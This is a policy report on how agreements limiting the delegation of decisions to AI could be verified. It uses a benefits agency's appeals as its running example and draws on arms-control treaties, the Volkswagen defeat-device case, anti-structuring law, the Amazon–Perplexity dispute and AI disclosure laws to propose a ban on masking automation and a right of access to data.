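Baker's cautious optimism about treaties on AI training depends on inspections and on mechanisms built into the chips. Baker found no known major failures in the strongest nuclear verification systems, but an earlier system for stopping the spread of nuclear weapons shows the risk of hidden sites. It concentrated on facilities that countries had declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite the inspections.

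Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, describe five ways for a state to look for hidden data centres without the other side's permission. The state could use satellites and aircraft, encourage whistleblowers, or study electricity use, customs records and financial transactions. They consider infrared cameras particularly promising, because large numbers of chips give off a lot of heat. They also suggest that a commitment not to interfere, like the one in START, would make remote sensing more effective. But they give a way around each method. For example, the owner of a secret data centre could build it underground and pump the heat into a large body of water, or put it inside a power station, where its electricity use would not stand out.

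How much a monitor can see depends on the size of the site. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, measured size by the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Their analysis and the MIRI draft together give this rough picture for sites that nobody is trying to hide:

| Size in H100 chips | What is visible from outside | Chance of finding it remotely |
|---|---|---|
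| 100,000 | Very large buildings and power supply, often reported in public | High |
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts of heat, with cooling towers or large chillers | Fairly high |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | Uncertain |
| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units | Low |

The 10-megawatt figure relies on one experiment, in which a program for recognizing data centres found every site above that size and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten add that nobody can rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if its owner actively hides it. Public sources also leave large gaps. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them, but the large sites it had identified held only 15 percent of the total.

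*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 study of six layers of verification, warns that remote methods would struggle to find data centres that are underwater or otherwise well hidden. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a large underwater site might be completely invisible once running. Satellites would be much more likely to detect it during construction or maintenance, if someone was watching the cable-laying ships and the yards where crews built it.

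Secret data centres may be hard to find, so Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would concentrate on tracking chips from the factory onwards. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that chips suit this approach because, like nuclear material, they are expensive and countable and come from few suppliers. Scher and Thiergart are less confident about monitoring AI in use, because a monitor would have to know about every running copy of a model. They also expect verification to need some participation from the monitored country.

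AI research leaves fewer physical traces than large-scale training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half the innovations behind two leading models were developed using less computing power than eight H100s provide. A cluster that small is "effectively undetectable". Scher lists 28 possible checks on research and expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective against secret projects.

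A benefits agency that delegates its appeals would be even harder to catch with these methods. It might rent computing power from a publicly known data centre that serves thousands of other customers, so counting the chips there would reveal nothing about the appeals.

### Five premises

Someone who wanted to base a delegation agreement on the 1972 clauses would have to rely on five premises:

1. The restricted activity leaves signs that are visible from outside.
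2. The monitor can collect those signs by its own means.
3. Each party is both monitor and monitored party, so restraint is mutual.
4. The parties that sign control everyone who has to comply.
5. Being seen to comply is worth more to each party than secrecy.

If all five are true, a promise not to interfere with monitoring or mask activity protects evidence the monitor can use, and the monitored party has a reason to keep the promise. All five were roughly true of missile launchers in 1972. Whether they are true of delegation depends partly on who makes the agreement. Two states might agree to keep certain military decisions in human hands, competing firms might agree to limit automation in their industry, or a government might set rules for its own agencies.

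### Signs visible from outside

A missile silo is large and fixed, but there may be no trace of whether an official or the software decided an appeal. Even a monitor with complete access to the agency's computers could struggle to tell whether an official read the file and agreed with the software's draft or signed the draft unread, because the computers do the same work in both cases.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) raises a broader objection by comparing AI with earlier arms control, classing chemical and biological facilities and nuclear materials as observable but AI as "unobservable (software)". *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms control relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and that there is no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes from AI in advance. "Unobservable"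 is too strong for AI in general, since satellites can find a large data centre, but it describes a delegated decision much better.

The superpowers had a similar difficulty with warheads, so they limited launchers, which they could count. A delegation agreement could also limit something countable that human decisions require, such as working time. Suppose the benefits agency has promised that an official will spend at least an hour on each appeal. If it employs 20 appeals officials who each work 1,600 hours a year, they can keep that promise for at most 32,000 appeals a year. If the agency closes 50,000 in a year, at least 18,000 claimants did not get the promised hour. An outsider could work this out from the staff numbers and the number of closed cases, without relying on what the agency says about its procedures.

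This calculation can expose a large violation but cannot establish compliance, because the agency could employ enough officials and still let them approve drafts all day. The launcher limits in SALT I had the same weakness.

The drafters could also make human decisions look different from automated ones. The literature review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes Hickey's 2024 proposal, which drew on the INF Treaty, to make permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart. The drafters could require an official at the benefits agency to hear each appeal in person. The claimant would then know that a human had been present, but not whether the human had decided independently.

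Agreements between states fit this premise worst. Governments make military decisions in places closed to outsiders, and many of those decisions never have a visible result. Firms leave more evidence that outsiders can see. In June 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, accounted for 4.5 percent of public commits (saved changes to code) on the code-sharing site GitHub. But a count of public commits misses the code a firm keeps private, and if the count relies on labels that the tool adds, a firm could remove them. Government agencies may be the easiest of the three to observe, because an agency that rules on appeals has to send each decision to someone outside. Claimants can compare their decision letters, even if they cannot see who wrote them.

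### Who collects the evidence

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development. That figure was for August, up from under 1 percent in February. AI developers would need figures like this if they agreed to limit how much of their research they delegated. But Anthropic measured its own work and used its own models to rate it. In 1972, the United States estimated the number of Soviet launchers from evidence it had collected itself. It would have had much less confidence in a number Moscow supplied, especially if Moscow had also decided what counted as a launcher.

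The lack of outside evidence is a general problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) argues that public tests of AI systems cannot reveal how much those systems speed up AI development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside the companies. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose that both companies and third parties track several measures, including how researchers divide their time and how much of the research budget goes on capital such as computers. Third parties would probably still need the companies' help, because timesheets and detailed budgets are rarely public. Outside AI research, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* warns that the data infrastructure for tracking AI's effects is having trouble keeping up.

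A company's own figures can still be informative, but the monitor has to consider what the company gains from them. Anthropic sells AI, so a high figure may help advertise its product. If an agreement capped delegation, Anthropic would instead have a reason to report a low figure. START I addressed a similar problem by letting each side compare the other's recordings of a missile test with the signals it had intercepted. Similarly, a company's figures would be more credible if a monitor independently held even a small part of the evidence.

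The supplier of an AI system may hold such evidence about its customers. Anthropic's *Economic Index* of September 2025 reported that 77 percent of business use through its programming interface, which connects a customer's software directly to Claude, showed patterns of automation, compared with about half of use on the company's chat website. A later edition found that automated use still dominated the programming interface. A supplier with such data might notice that a benefits agency had started sending it whole case files and asking for rulings.

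A supplier still would not know whether an official read the rulings before they went out. It might also hesitate to expose an important customer, much as Planet had commercial reasons to accept Washington's request to withhold pictures. An agency that wanted to avoid exposure could run a model on its own computers.

States have their own ways to collect information, but satellites would be of little use for monitoring decisions delegated to automated systems. States would have to rely on informants, intercepted communications and hacking. Firms can study each other's products and public statements but have few lawful ways to see how a competitor works inside. A government can usually order its agencies to hand over their records, so it does not need an independent way to collect them. Claimants and journalists cannot order this, so they would need a right to the data before they could check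 the government's account.

### Mutual restraint

In 1972, each superpower could interfere with the other's satellites, so each had a reason to leave the other's alone. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a similar bargain between two countries that agree to pause AI development. Both benefit if both comply, but each is tempted to advance in secret. Monitoring can deter this if it detects the cheating early enough for the other country to respond.

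Two countries can cooperate only if the cost of enough monitoring to deter cheating, *m*, is no greater than the smaller of their gains from cooperating, *g*₁ and *g*₂.

In Gan's example, one country starts six months behind the other. If the leader stopped and the follower did not, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it would have less and less to copy as the gap closed. But both countries keep installing chips during the pause, so a secret programme would make faster progress the later it began. After two years, catching up would take less than six months. Deterring a secret programme takes more monitoring when there is less time to respond, and after about 19 months the cost becomes too high. The agreement could last almost 32 months if monitoring cost half as much, but would be impossible from the start if it cost twice as much. Gan assumed the payoffs, so these dates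 are only illustrations.

The condition shows that reciprocity is missing between a benefits agency and a claimants' association. The association has no appeals to automate, so it cannot offer similar restraint in return. If the agency gains nothing else from the agreement, its *g* is zero and any cost of monitoring is too high. The agency then has no reason of its own to sign, and little reason to avoid masking if somebody makes it sign.

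People often accept one-sided monitoring when the law requires it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, as Scher notes, and the plants' owners do not inspect the commission in return. But the commission has legal authority over the plants, which neither superpower had over the other. A government could likewise require its agencies to accept monitoring, or make part of their budget depend on accepting it. It could still borrow the wording of the 1972 clauses, but compliance would depend on its authority over the agencies.

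Firms in the same industry are closer to the 1972 situation. Two insurers might each prefer to keep people in charge of disputed claims, but worry that the other will save money by quietly automating those decisions. Each could then offer to hold back if the other does too. Gan points out that cooperation is easier when there are few parties and they share a large stake, which might describe the leading AI developers but not thousands of insurers and employers.

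Between states, the premise can hold if both sides have something comparable to give up. It might fail if one military had automated much more than the other, because a limit would then require one side to give up far more. Mutual interest does not guarantee an agreement either. In Gan's model, both countries may race even when a pause would leave both better off.

### Control over those who must comply

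The American and Soviet governments owned the missiles they agreed to limit, and nobody could build a silo without their permission. Private companies develop most leading AI systems, and almost any organization can use them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 100 kilowatts. An organization needs only a subscription to delegate a decision to AI, so a broad agreement might have to cover far more organizations than there are data centres.

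Governments have made treaty promises on behalf of private industry before. Scher and colleagues mention the 1998 law that applied the Chemical Weapons Convention to American companies, and changes to the Clean Air Act that implemented an international ban on ozone-depleting chemicals. So a state can limit what an industry does without owning it, if it passes and enforces laws to do so.

The other state then has to check whether that enforcement is real. Koopmanschap and Barten say their analysis does not cover how the United States and China would do this. The MIRI draft suggests placing American and Chinese auditors inside selected high-risk organizations. This might be practical for a few AI developers, but governments are unlikely to let foreign auditors work in every bank, hospital and benefits office.

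Even an organization's managers may not control how its staff use AI. An official with forty appeals to finish could photograph a file with a personal phone, ask a chatbot for a ruling and type out the answer. The managers would have made their promise in good faith, and the agency's records would show a human at work. Staff at a missile base could not have built an extra silo without their commanders knowing.

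One possible remedy, suggested by Scher, is for five or more employees from different divisions to regularly sign a statement that their organization is not doing any banned research. This would be cheap, but Scher considers it ineffective against a highly competent adversary. It could also miss the official with the phone, whose colleagues might sign honestly because they had not noticed anything.

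A government has the most direct control over its own agencies, though contractors and independent local authorities may not have to follow its instructions. Firms can promise only for themselves, and a competitor that refuses to sign may undercut them. Competition law can also restrict agreements between rivals. States can control firms through legislation, but the more organizations an agreement covers, the harder it is for each state to believe that the other's legislation works.

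### Openness and secrecy

The bargain of 1972 required only that each superpower gain more from watching and reassuring the other than it lost by being watched. That condition often fails even for weapons. Gan cites an argument by Coe and Vaynman that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. A map of missile bases, for example, would help both an inspector and someone planning an attack. Gan's model counts only the resources that monitoring uses up, so an agreement may be harder to sustain than the model suggests.

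Governments can also decide that protecting business secrets matters more than verification. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal inspection process. The United States rejected a proposed way of verifying the convention because of concerns about proprietary information. Without verification, the Soviet Union was able to develop biological weapons secretly until defectors exposed the programme.

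But governments have accepted surprisingly intrusive arrangements when they wanted an agreement enough. Baker notes that nearly all states disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities were, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Better technology could also reduce how much a monitored party has to reveal. Scher describes a system in which an AI reads a company's code and tells the inspectors only whether it has found banned research. The inspectors would have to be sure the AI had seen all the code and nobody had tricked it, but the company could keep most of its secrets.

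Two states might each want to show that people still control their nuclear weapons, because a rival that doubted this might be more likely to panic in a crisis. But details of how launch orders reach the missiles could help an enemy block those orders. The premise may therefore hold for a general assurance but not for the evidence that would make it believable.

Some firms could profit from being checked. A private clinic might attract more patients if an outside monitor could confirm that its doctors really read the scans. This works only if patients care who reads their scans and cannot easily find out themselves. A firm whose customers care mainly about price has less to gain, and a record of which decisions it delegates could show competitors how it cuts costs.

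A benefits agency ought to have less to hide, since it has no competitors and spends public money. It has good reasons to protect claimants' medical records and its methods of detecting fraud, but these do not justify hiding how many appeals its officials actually read. Its managers may still prefer secrecy, because if it came out that software had decided thousands of appeals, the agency might have to reopen them and the minister responsible would have to explain what had happened. Even if the government could see the agency's records, it might have good political reasons not to show them to anyone else.

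## A rule against masking automation

Even if the law requires an agency to accept monitoring, managers who prefer secrecy could alter the evidence the monitor sees. A delegation agreement would therefore need its own version of the 1972 ban on deliberate concealment.

### An illustrative clause

The following clause is an illustration written for this report, and no existing agreement contains it. In this example, a benefits agency has promised that a human official will read the file and decide each appeal.

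1. The agency shall not mask its use of AI in deciding appeals.
2. Whatever its reasons, the agency shall not adopt a practice that prevents a monitor from checking whether officials decide appeals, unless it first gives the monitor another way to check.
3. The agency may continue the practices listed in the annex, in the form described there.
4. Work that a contractor or supplier does on the agency's behalf counts as the agency's own.

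Under paragraph 1, a practice is masking only if it is meant to mislead a monitor, an intent test like the one in SALT II's definition of deliberate concealment. A monitor would therefore usually need a leaked memo or a whistleblower to prove a breach.

Paragraph 2 works more like New START and depends only on effects. On its own, such a rule could stop an agency from replacing its software or redesigning its letters. The agency can avoid this by offering the monitor other, equally good evidence.

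A rule about effects also requires both sides to know what the monitor needs, a question the superpowers never settled in the telemetry dispute. The agreement could list a few essential records, such as the times when an official opened each file and when the agency issued the ruling. The monitor could keep its other methods secret, and paragraph 1 would still prohibit the agency from deliberately defeating them. To complain that the agency had defeated a secret method, the monitor would have to reveal it, but perhaps only to whoever was judging the complaint.

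Paragraph 3 replaces the general exemption for "current" practices with a list. SALT II took this approach with the Soviet Tupolev-142, an anti-submarine aircraft that closely resembled a heavy bomber. The two sides exempted it by name "in [its] current configuration", allowed improvements for its anti-submarine role, and stated that the exemption set no precedent for classifying future types. An agency's annex could describe its standard letters with similar precision.

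### Five hard cases

An agency is masking automation if software decides an appeal and the agency puts an official's name on the letter to suggest that a person decided it. If the official read the file and decided the appeal, the letter can carry the official's name even if AI wrote it, because the agency promised a human decision and made no promise about who would write the letter. Some agencies print the director's name on every letter, but nobody supposes that the director has seen them all, so this practice could go in the annex.

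A clerk who approves the software's rulings without reading the files breaks the agency's main promise. This is also masking if managers keep the approval step so that the records will show a human decision, but not if busy clerks have simply stopped reading, because then nobody is trying to mislead the monitor. The monitor may be unable to tell which happened. But if the records show that clerks approve rulings without opening the files, it can still prove that the main promise was broken, which is the more serious breach.

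An agency might also send its appeals to a contractor whose software decides them, which would leave little evidence of automation on the agency's own computers. Agencies often use contractors to save money, so this is masking only if the agency did it to hide the evidence from the monitor. The motive is less important under paragraph 4, which makes the agency responsible for the contractor's decisions and requires it to provide the same records as if its own staff had made them. If the contractor refuses to supply the records, the agency has to find another contractor.

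Encrypting claimants' medical records is not masking, because the agency does it to protect the claimants, and a monitor can check who decided an appeal without reading a diagnosis. The agency may also have good security reasons to encrypt the log of when officials opened files. But the monitor needs that log, so under paragraph 2 the agency would have to supply a key or a separate copy.

A style guide that makes all letters alike removes differences in wording that might have helped a monitor tell an official's writing from a machine's. It can also make an honest agency look automated, since forty officials following the same guide will use the same phrases. An agency that wrote the guide years ago to make its letters clearer was not masking. If managers introduced it a month after a claimants' association published an analysis of the agency's letters, the timing is suspicious, but claimants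 may also have complained that month that they couldn't understand the letters. Paragraph 2 avoids the argument about motive by allowing the agency to use its new guide once it has given the monitor something to replace the lost evidence.

### What the ban adds

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a ban on masking could help a monitor, and how poorly chosen exemptions could undo the benefit. Suppose that 1,000 agencies have made the promise and one in ten breaks it. All 100 violators mask, so only 20 percent of them still show the signature the monitor is looking for. Five percent of the 900 compliant agencies also show it, for innocent reasons such as a night shift. The monitor therefore flags 20 violators and 45 compliant agencies, so 31 percent of its 65 flags are correct.

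Masking may leave traces, such as records edited after the event. Suppose the monitor also flags these traces and finds them in 30 percent of violators and 2 percent of compliant agencies, independently of the signature. A violator now escapes only if it shows neither sign. The chance of this is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so the monitor flags 44 of the 100 violators. A compliant agency shows neither sign with a probability of 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931, so the monitor flags about 62 of the 900. Of the 106 flagged agencies, 44 are now violators, or 41 percent.

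Without a ban, the monitor could still look for these traces, but the agency could refuse to explain them, or could even admit to masking, without breaking the agreement. The ban makes a trace evidence of a possible breach, which the agency has to explain.

The benefit depends on compliant agencies rarely doing things that look like masking. Suppose that 15 percent of them do, perhaps because they delete old records to protect privacy. A compliant agency then has a 0.95 × 0.85 = 0.8075 chance of avoiding a flag, and the monitor flags about 173 of them. It still finds the same 44 violators, but only 20 percent of the flagged agencies are violators. If innocent practices look like masking at more than about 6 percent of compliant agencies, flags are less reliable than when the monitor used the signature alone.

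The annex can reduce these false alarms, but violators may also take advantage of it. Suppose that exempting the common innocent practices brings the 15 percent back down to 2 percent, but some violators use the exemptions to hide, so the monitor finds traces in only 20 percent of violators. It then flags 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36 percent of violators, and 37 percent of its flags are correct.

| What the monitor flags | Violators flagged, of 100 | Compliant agencies flagged, of 900 | Flags that are right |
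|---|---|---|---|
| Signature only | 20 | 45 | 31% |
| Signature or traces of masking | 44 | 62 | 41% |
| The same, when innocent practices often look like masking | 44 | 173 | 20% |
| The same, after exempting common innocent practices | 36 | 62 | 37% |

In this example, the exemptions are worth having even though they let eight violators escape. The drafters should exempt practices that many honest agencies follow and that hide little. Exempting a rare practice that hides a lot would prevent few false alarms and could protect many violators.

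A monitor with limited time could begin with agencies that show both signs. In the second row, only about seven agencies would show both, and six of them would be violators. These figures depend heavily on the signs being independent, and they may not be. An agency that masks skilfully might suppress the signature completely and still leave a trace, in which case fewer violators would show both.

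### Defeat devices and Volkswagen

The United States already bans a kind of masking in vehicle emissions. The Clean Air Act prohibits making, selling or installing a part whose principal effect is to bypass or defeat a vehicle's emission controls, if the person knows or should know that the part is for this use. The Environmental Protection Agency's regulations define a "defeat device" largely by its effect, as a device that makes the controls less effective in conditions a driver can reasonably expect in normal use. Exceptions include devices the vehicle needs to protect it from damage or accidents.

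The ban also covers people who supply the parts. A delegation agreement could likewise prohibit companies from selling software designed for masking. The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues would similarly restrict research that endangers its verification methods.

Volkswagen broke the American rule with software in its diesel cars. According to the agency's notice of violation of September 2015, the software detected an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and how long the engine had been running. It applied the full emission controls during the test and weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

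Official laboratory tests missed this because Volkswagen had designed the software to pass them. The first strong evidence came from West Virginia University researchers working for a nonprofit, the International Council on Clean Transportation, who fitted three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on ordinary roads. They reported in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014) that a Volkswagen Jetta exceeded the limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and a Volkswagen Passat by a factor of 5 to 20. The third car, a BMW, generally met the limit, so road driving alone could not explain the Volkswagens' results.

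The researchers had found a discrepancy but did not know its cause. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, and recalled cars in December 2014 to update their software. California's regulators tested the updated cars and found the emissions were still too high. Volkswagen admitted to the defeat device in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. An American court sentenced Oliver Schmidt, a Volkswagen manager, to seven years in prison.

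It took both outside researchers and regulators to expose Volkswagen. The researchers could test a car in California without the manufacturer's permission, but they could not make the company explain the results. The regulators could, because Volkswagen needed their approval to sell its cars. Monitors of a delegation agreement would have a harder time because a benefits agency, unlike a car, cannot be borrowed and tested independently.

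EU law contains a similar exception for protecting the engine, and it caused trouble. In 2022 the Court of Justice considered Volkswagen software that kept one part of the exhaust-cleaning system fully effective only between 15 and 33 degrees Celsius. The court held that a manufacturer could not rely on the exception if the software would have to reduce exhaust cleaning for most of the year under normal driving conditions. An annex of permitted practices would need a similar limit. For example, an agency that may withhold records during a security emergency should not be able to declare an emergency that lasts ten months.

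### Splitting transactions to avoid a report

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury. Since 1986, federal law has also prohibited structuring, which means splitting up a transaction to avoid the report. Structuring is a crime even if the customer earned the money legally, so prosecutors do not have to prove that the customer was hiding another offence. Similarly, under a ban on masking, a monitor could prove a breach without proving that software had decided any appeals.

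The law depends on intent, and the courts had to decide what kind it required. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a gambler who owed money to a Nevada casino had gone from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the prosecution had not proved that he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later the same year. Prosecutors now have to prove only that a person meant to avoid the report, which is easier but still leaves room for innocent explanations.

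A shopkeeper may deposit $9,000 at a time because the shop's insurance covers no more cash than that. But the Internal Revenue Service seized money from many small businesses because of their deposit patterns. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of these investigations and, in about nine out of ten, found no evidence that the money came from an illegal source. Some of the owners may still have meant to avoid the reports, but the agency had often taken the money before hearing their explanations, treating a suspicious pattern as proof. In 2019 Congress restricted such seizures mainly to money from illegal sources and gave owners a right to a prompt hearing.

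### Amazon and the unidentified agent

A dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity concerns masking more directly. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional AI agent that can shop for the user. Browsers normally send each website a line of text, called a user-agent string, that describes the software. Perplexity chose not to send Amazon a string that would show when a customer was using the agent. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) called this choice the core of the dispute and noted that the string would have let Amazon block the agent.

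In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Moez Kaba (2025) accused Perplexity of passing Comet off as Google's Chrome browser. He wrote that Amazon blocked the agent in August 2025 and that Perplexity released a new version within 24 hours to get around the block. If so, the new version looks like masking, because Perplexity changed its software in response to a monitor. But the companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string after the block.

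Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a law firm's summary of the case, reports that a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction on 9 March 2026. An appeals court lifted it in August. Amazon had relied on laws against hacking, which apply to someone who accesses a computer without permission. Smith wrote that the customers, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, using Perplexity's agent as a tool. The court therefore did not have to decide whether the agent should have identified itself. It also left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service.

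The appeals court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). According to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Around the same time, it blocked Meta's assistant Muse from its store, complaining among other things that Muse did not identify itself while browsing. On 1 December, Eslinger reported in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026) that a judge had dismissed parts of the amended lawsuit but let Amazon's claims about Perplexity's agent on iPhones and iPads go ahead. That decision does not establish that the claims are true.

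The case illustrates why an agreement should prohibit masking directly. Because the law concerned access to computers, the court discussed whose computer had contacted whose, and the alleged disguise had little effect on the result. Paragraph 4 of the illustrative clause would also avoid much of the argument over who is responsible by making the agency answer for the software it uses, whoever runs it.

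Perplexity also had an understandable reason not to identify its agent, because Amazon sells AI agents of its own and could use the identification to shut out a competitor. In The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, a Perplexity spokesperson defended "the right of internet users to choose whatever AI they want". Amazon's position as a competitor doesn't excuse passing one product off as another, if Perplexity did so. But organizations will be more willing to identify their AI if the monitor may use the information only to check compliance.

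### Laws that require AI to be disclosed

Under a disclosure law, an organization can be in breach by staying silent, so nobody has to prove that it altered any evidence. The EU's AI Act has several disclosure duties, which began to apply on 2 August 2026. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output so that software can recognize it as AI-generated, although the EU gave systems already on the market a few extra months to comply. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

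Another duty in the Act comes closer to the benefits example. Organizations that use certain "high-risk" AI systems to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people so. This includes public authorities that use AI to assess whether someone qualifies for benefits. The duty was due to begin in August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules, and the first group now starts on 2 December 2027. Even then, a claimant who is told that AI helped with a decision will not know from that whether an official also read the file.

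California has several narrower laws. Since July 2019 it has prohibited people from using an undisclosed bot to deceive someone in order to sell them something or influence their vote. This law applies only if the person intended to deceive, and a clear disclosure is enough to comply. Since January 2025, state agencies that use generative AI to communicate directly with people about benefits have had to tell them so and explain how to reach a human employee. The state's AI Transparency Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026 after a seven-month delay, requires large AI providers to put hidden marks in generated images, video and audio. It does not cover text, so it would not help people identify an AI-written decision letter.

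Some of these laws make an exception for human review. The AI Act requires publishers to disclose that AI generated a text informing the public about a matter of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. California requires clinics to label AI-written messages about a patient's health unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed them. These exceptions are reasonable, but they give organizations an incentive to record a review that hardly took place. Neither law sets a minimum time for the review, so a regulator might have to decide whether a quick look counts as one.

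### Judging complaints and setting penalties

Neither the agency nor a claimants' association should decide whether the agency has masked its automation, because the agency would be judging itself and the association wants its members to win their appeals. A government could give the job to an ombudsman whom ministers cannot dismiss for an unwelcome ruling. Competing firms could choose an arbitrator when they sign their agreement. States would be less likely to accept an outside judge, and might end up with a body like the Standing Consultative Commission, which could discuss a complaint but not impose a penalty.

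Most flags are wrong even in the most favourable row of the table, so a flag should prompt a question to the agency before any accusation. The agency might have 30 days to explain what the monitor detected or offer other evidence, and the ombudsman could keep this stage private. If the explanation was unsatisfactory, the ombudsman would examine a sample of case records and publish the result.

The ombudsman would also need to know who has to prove what. The agency should have to show that a new practice leaves the monitor another way to check, since the agency chose the practice and holds the records. If the monitor alleges masking, it should have to prove intent, because such an accusation of dishonesty could end somebody's career.

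Under Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, if a party fails to preserve electronic evidence in order to deprive its opponent of it, the judge may presume that the evidence was unfavourable to that party. Similarly, once a monitor had proved masking, the ombudsman could presume that software had decided the affected appeals, so the agency would gain nothing from having hidden the evidence.

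The penalty has to account for violators who escape detection. Suppose an agency saves 2 million dollars by letting software decide its appeals. If the monitor flags 44 percent of violators and the ombudsman confirms half of those cases, the agency has a 22 percent chance of being caught. The penalty would have to exceed about 9 million dollars (2 million divided by 0.22) for the agency to expect to lose money by cheating. The penalty for masking should also be higher than the penalty for the broken promise alone, or an agency that had already broken its promise would have little to lose by hiding the breach.

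Fines of that size could deter a company but work poorly against a public agency, since taxpayers would pay them and the smaller budget might hurt claimants. The ombudsman could instead order officials to rehear every affected appeal. This would help the claimants directly but would be a weak deterrent by itself, because it mostly makes the agency do work it should have done already. The managers who ordered the masking should therefore risk losing their jobs, and those who report a lapse before the monitor finds it should be treated much more leniently.

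## A right of outsiders to observable data

A ban on masking protects evidence a monitor can already collect. A benefits agency that keeps nearly all its records on its own computers has little to mask, so a claimants' association might learn almost nothing even if the agency obeyed the ban. A delegation agreement would therefore also need guaranteed access, which is a duty to let qualified outsiders collect or receive specified observable data about an organization.

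### Three kinds of duty

An organization might owe a monitor any of three things:

- **Not to obstruct someone who is looking.** The agency would not threaten the association for asking claimants to send in copies of their letters.
- **To leave data where outsiders can see them.** The agency would keep printing the date of the ruling and the name of the office on every letter.
- **To hand data over.** The agency would send the association a file showing when an official opened each case.

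The satellite clauses fully imposed only the duty not to obstruct monitoring. They partly imposed a duty to leave things visible, since each side had to avoid deliberate concealment but could continue the practices that already hid its weapons. They did not require either government to give the other photographs, because both could take their own. If the same clauses applied to automation, the association could monitor without obstruction but would have very little data to observe.

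The superpowers later shared recordings of missile tests, but only with each other. Under two other treaties, states that had collected no evidence themselves also received some.

### Aerial photographs and test-ban data

The Treaty on Open Skies, signed in 1992 and in force since 2002, lets its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. Each member has a "passive quota", the number of flights it must accept (treaty text, OSCE). *Cooperative transparency* (Spitzer, 2019) explains that both the observing and the observed country receive copies of the pictures. The observed country can therefore dispute a mistaken interpretation. According to The Moscow Times (2020), all the other members can request copies too, which helps small countries that have no reconnaissance satellites.

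Only governments have these rights. The treaty restricts the pictures to treaty purposes, so a journalist cannot demand a copy. A country also loses these rights when it leaves the treaty. The United States withdrew in November 2020, after Secretary of State Mike Pompeo accused Russia of blocking flights over the Kaliningrad enclave and of apparently using the pictures to help target infrastructure. Russia then asked the remaining members, many of them American allies, to guarantee that they would not pass pictures to the United States. It did not get the assurances it wanted and withdrew in December 2021.

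The observing country must also give at least 72 hours' notice before its team arrives for a flight, according to a commentary on the treaty published by the Federation of American Scientists. Crews can move vehicles under a roof in that time, although they can't move an airfield. A benefits agency with three days' notice of a visit could easily have its officials read every file while the visitors were there.

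The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty provides for data sharing on a larger scale. Its network is designed to have 321 monitoring stations around the world, which detect shock waves in the ground, sea and air or sample the air for radioactive particles. The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna, which passes the data and its own analysis to member states, including those that host no station. Most of the network is operating, although the treaty is not in force.

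The treaty also requires verification "in the least intrusive manner possible" and lets its organization request only the data it needs, according to the text reproduced by the Department of Justice Canada. Another paragraph, published by the CTBTO, the body that is setting up the network, requires members to keep confidential anything they receive in confidence and to use it only in connection with the treaty. The public has no general right to the data, though the organization chooses to share some of them with tsunami-warning centres and approved researchers.

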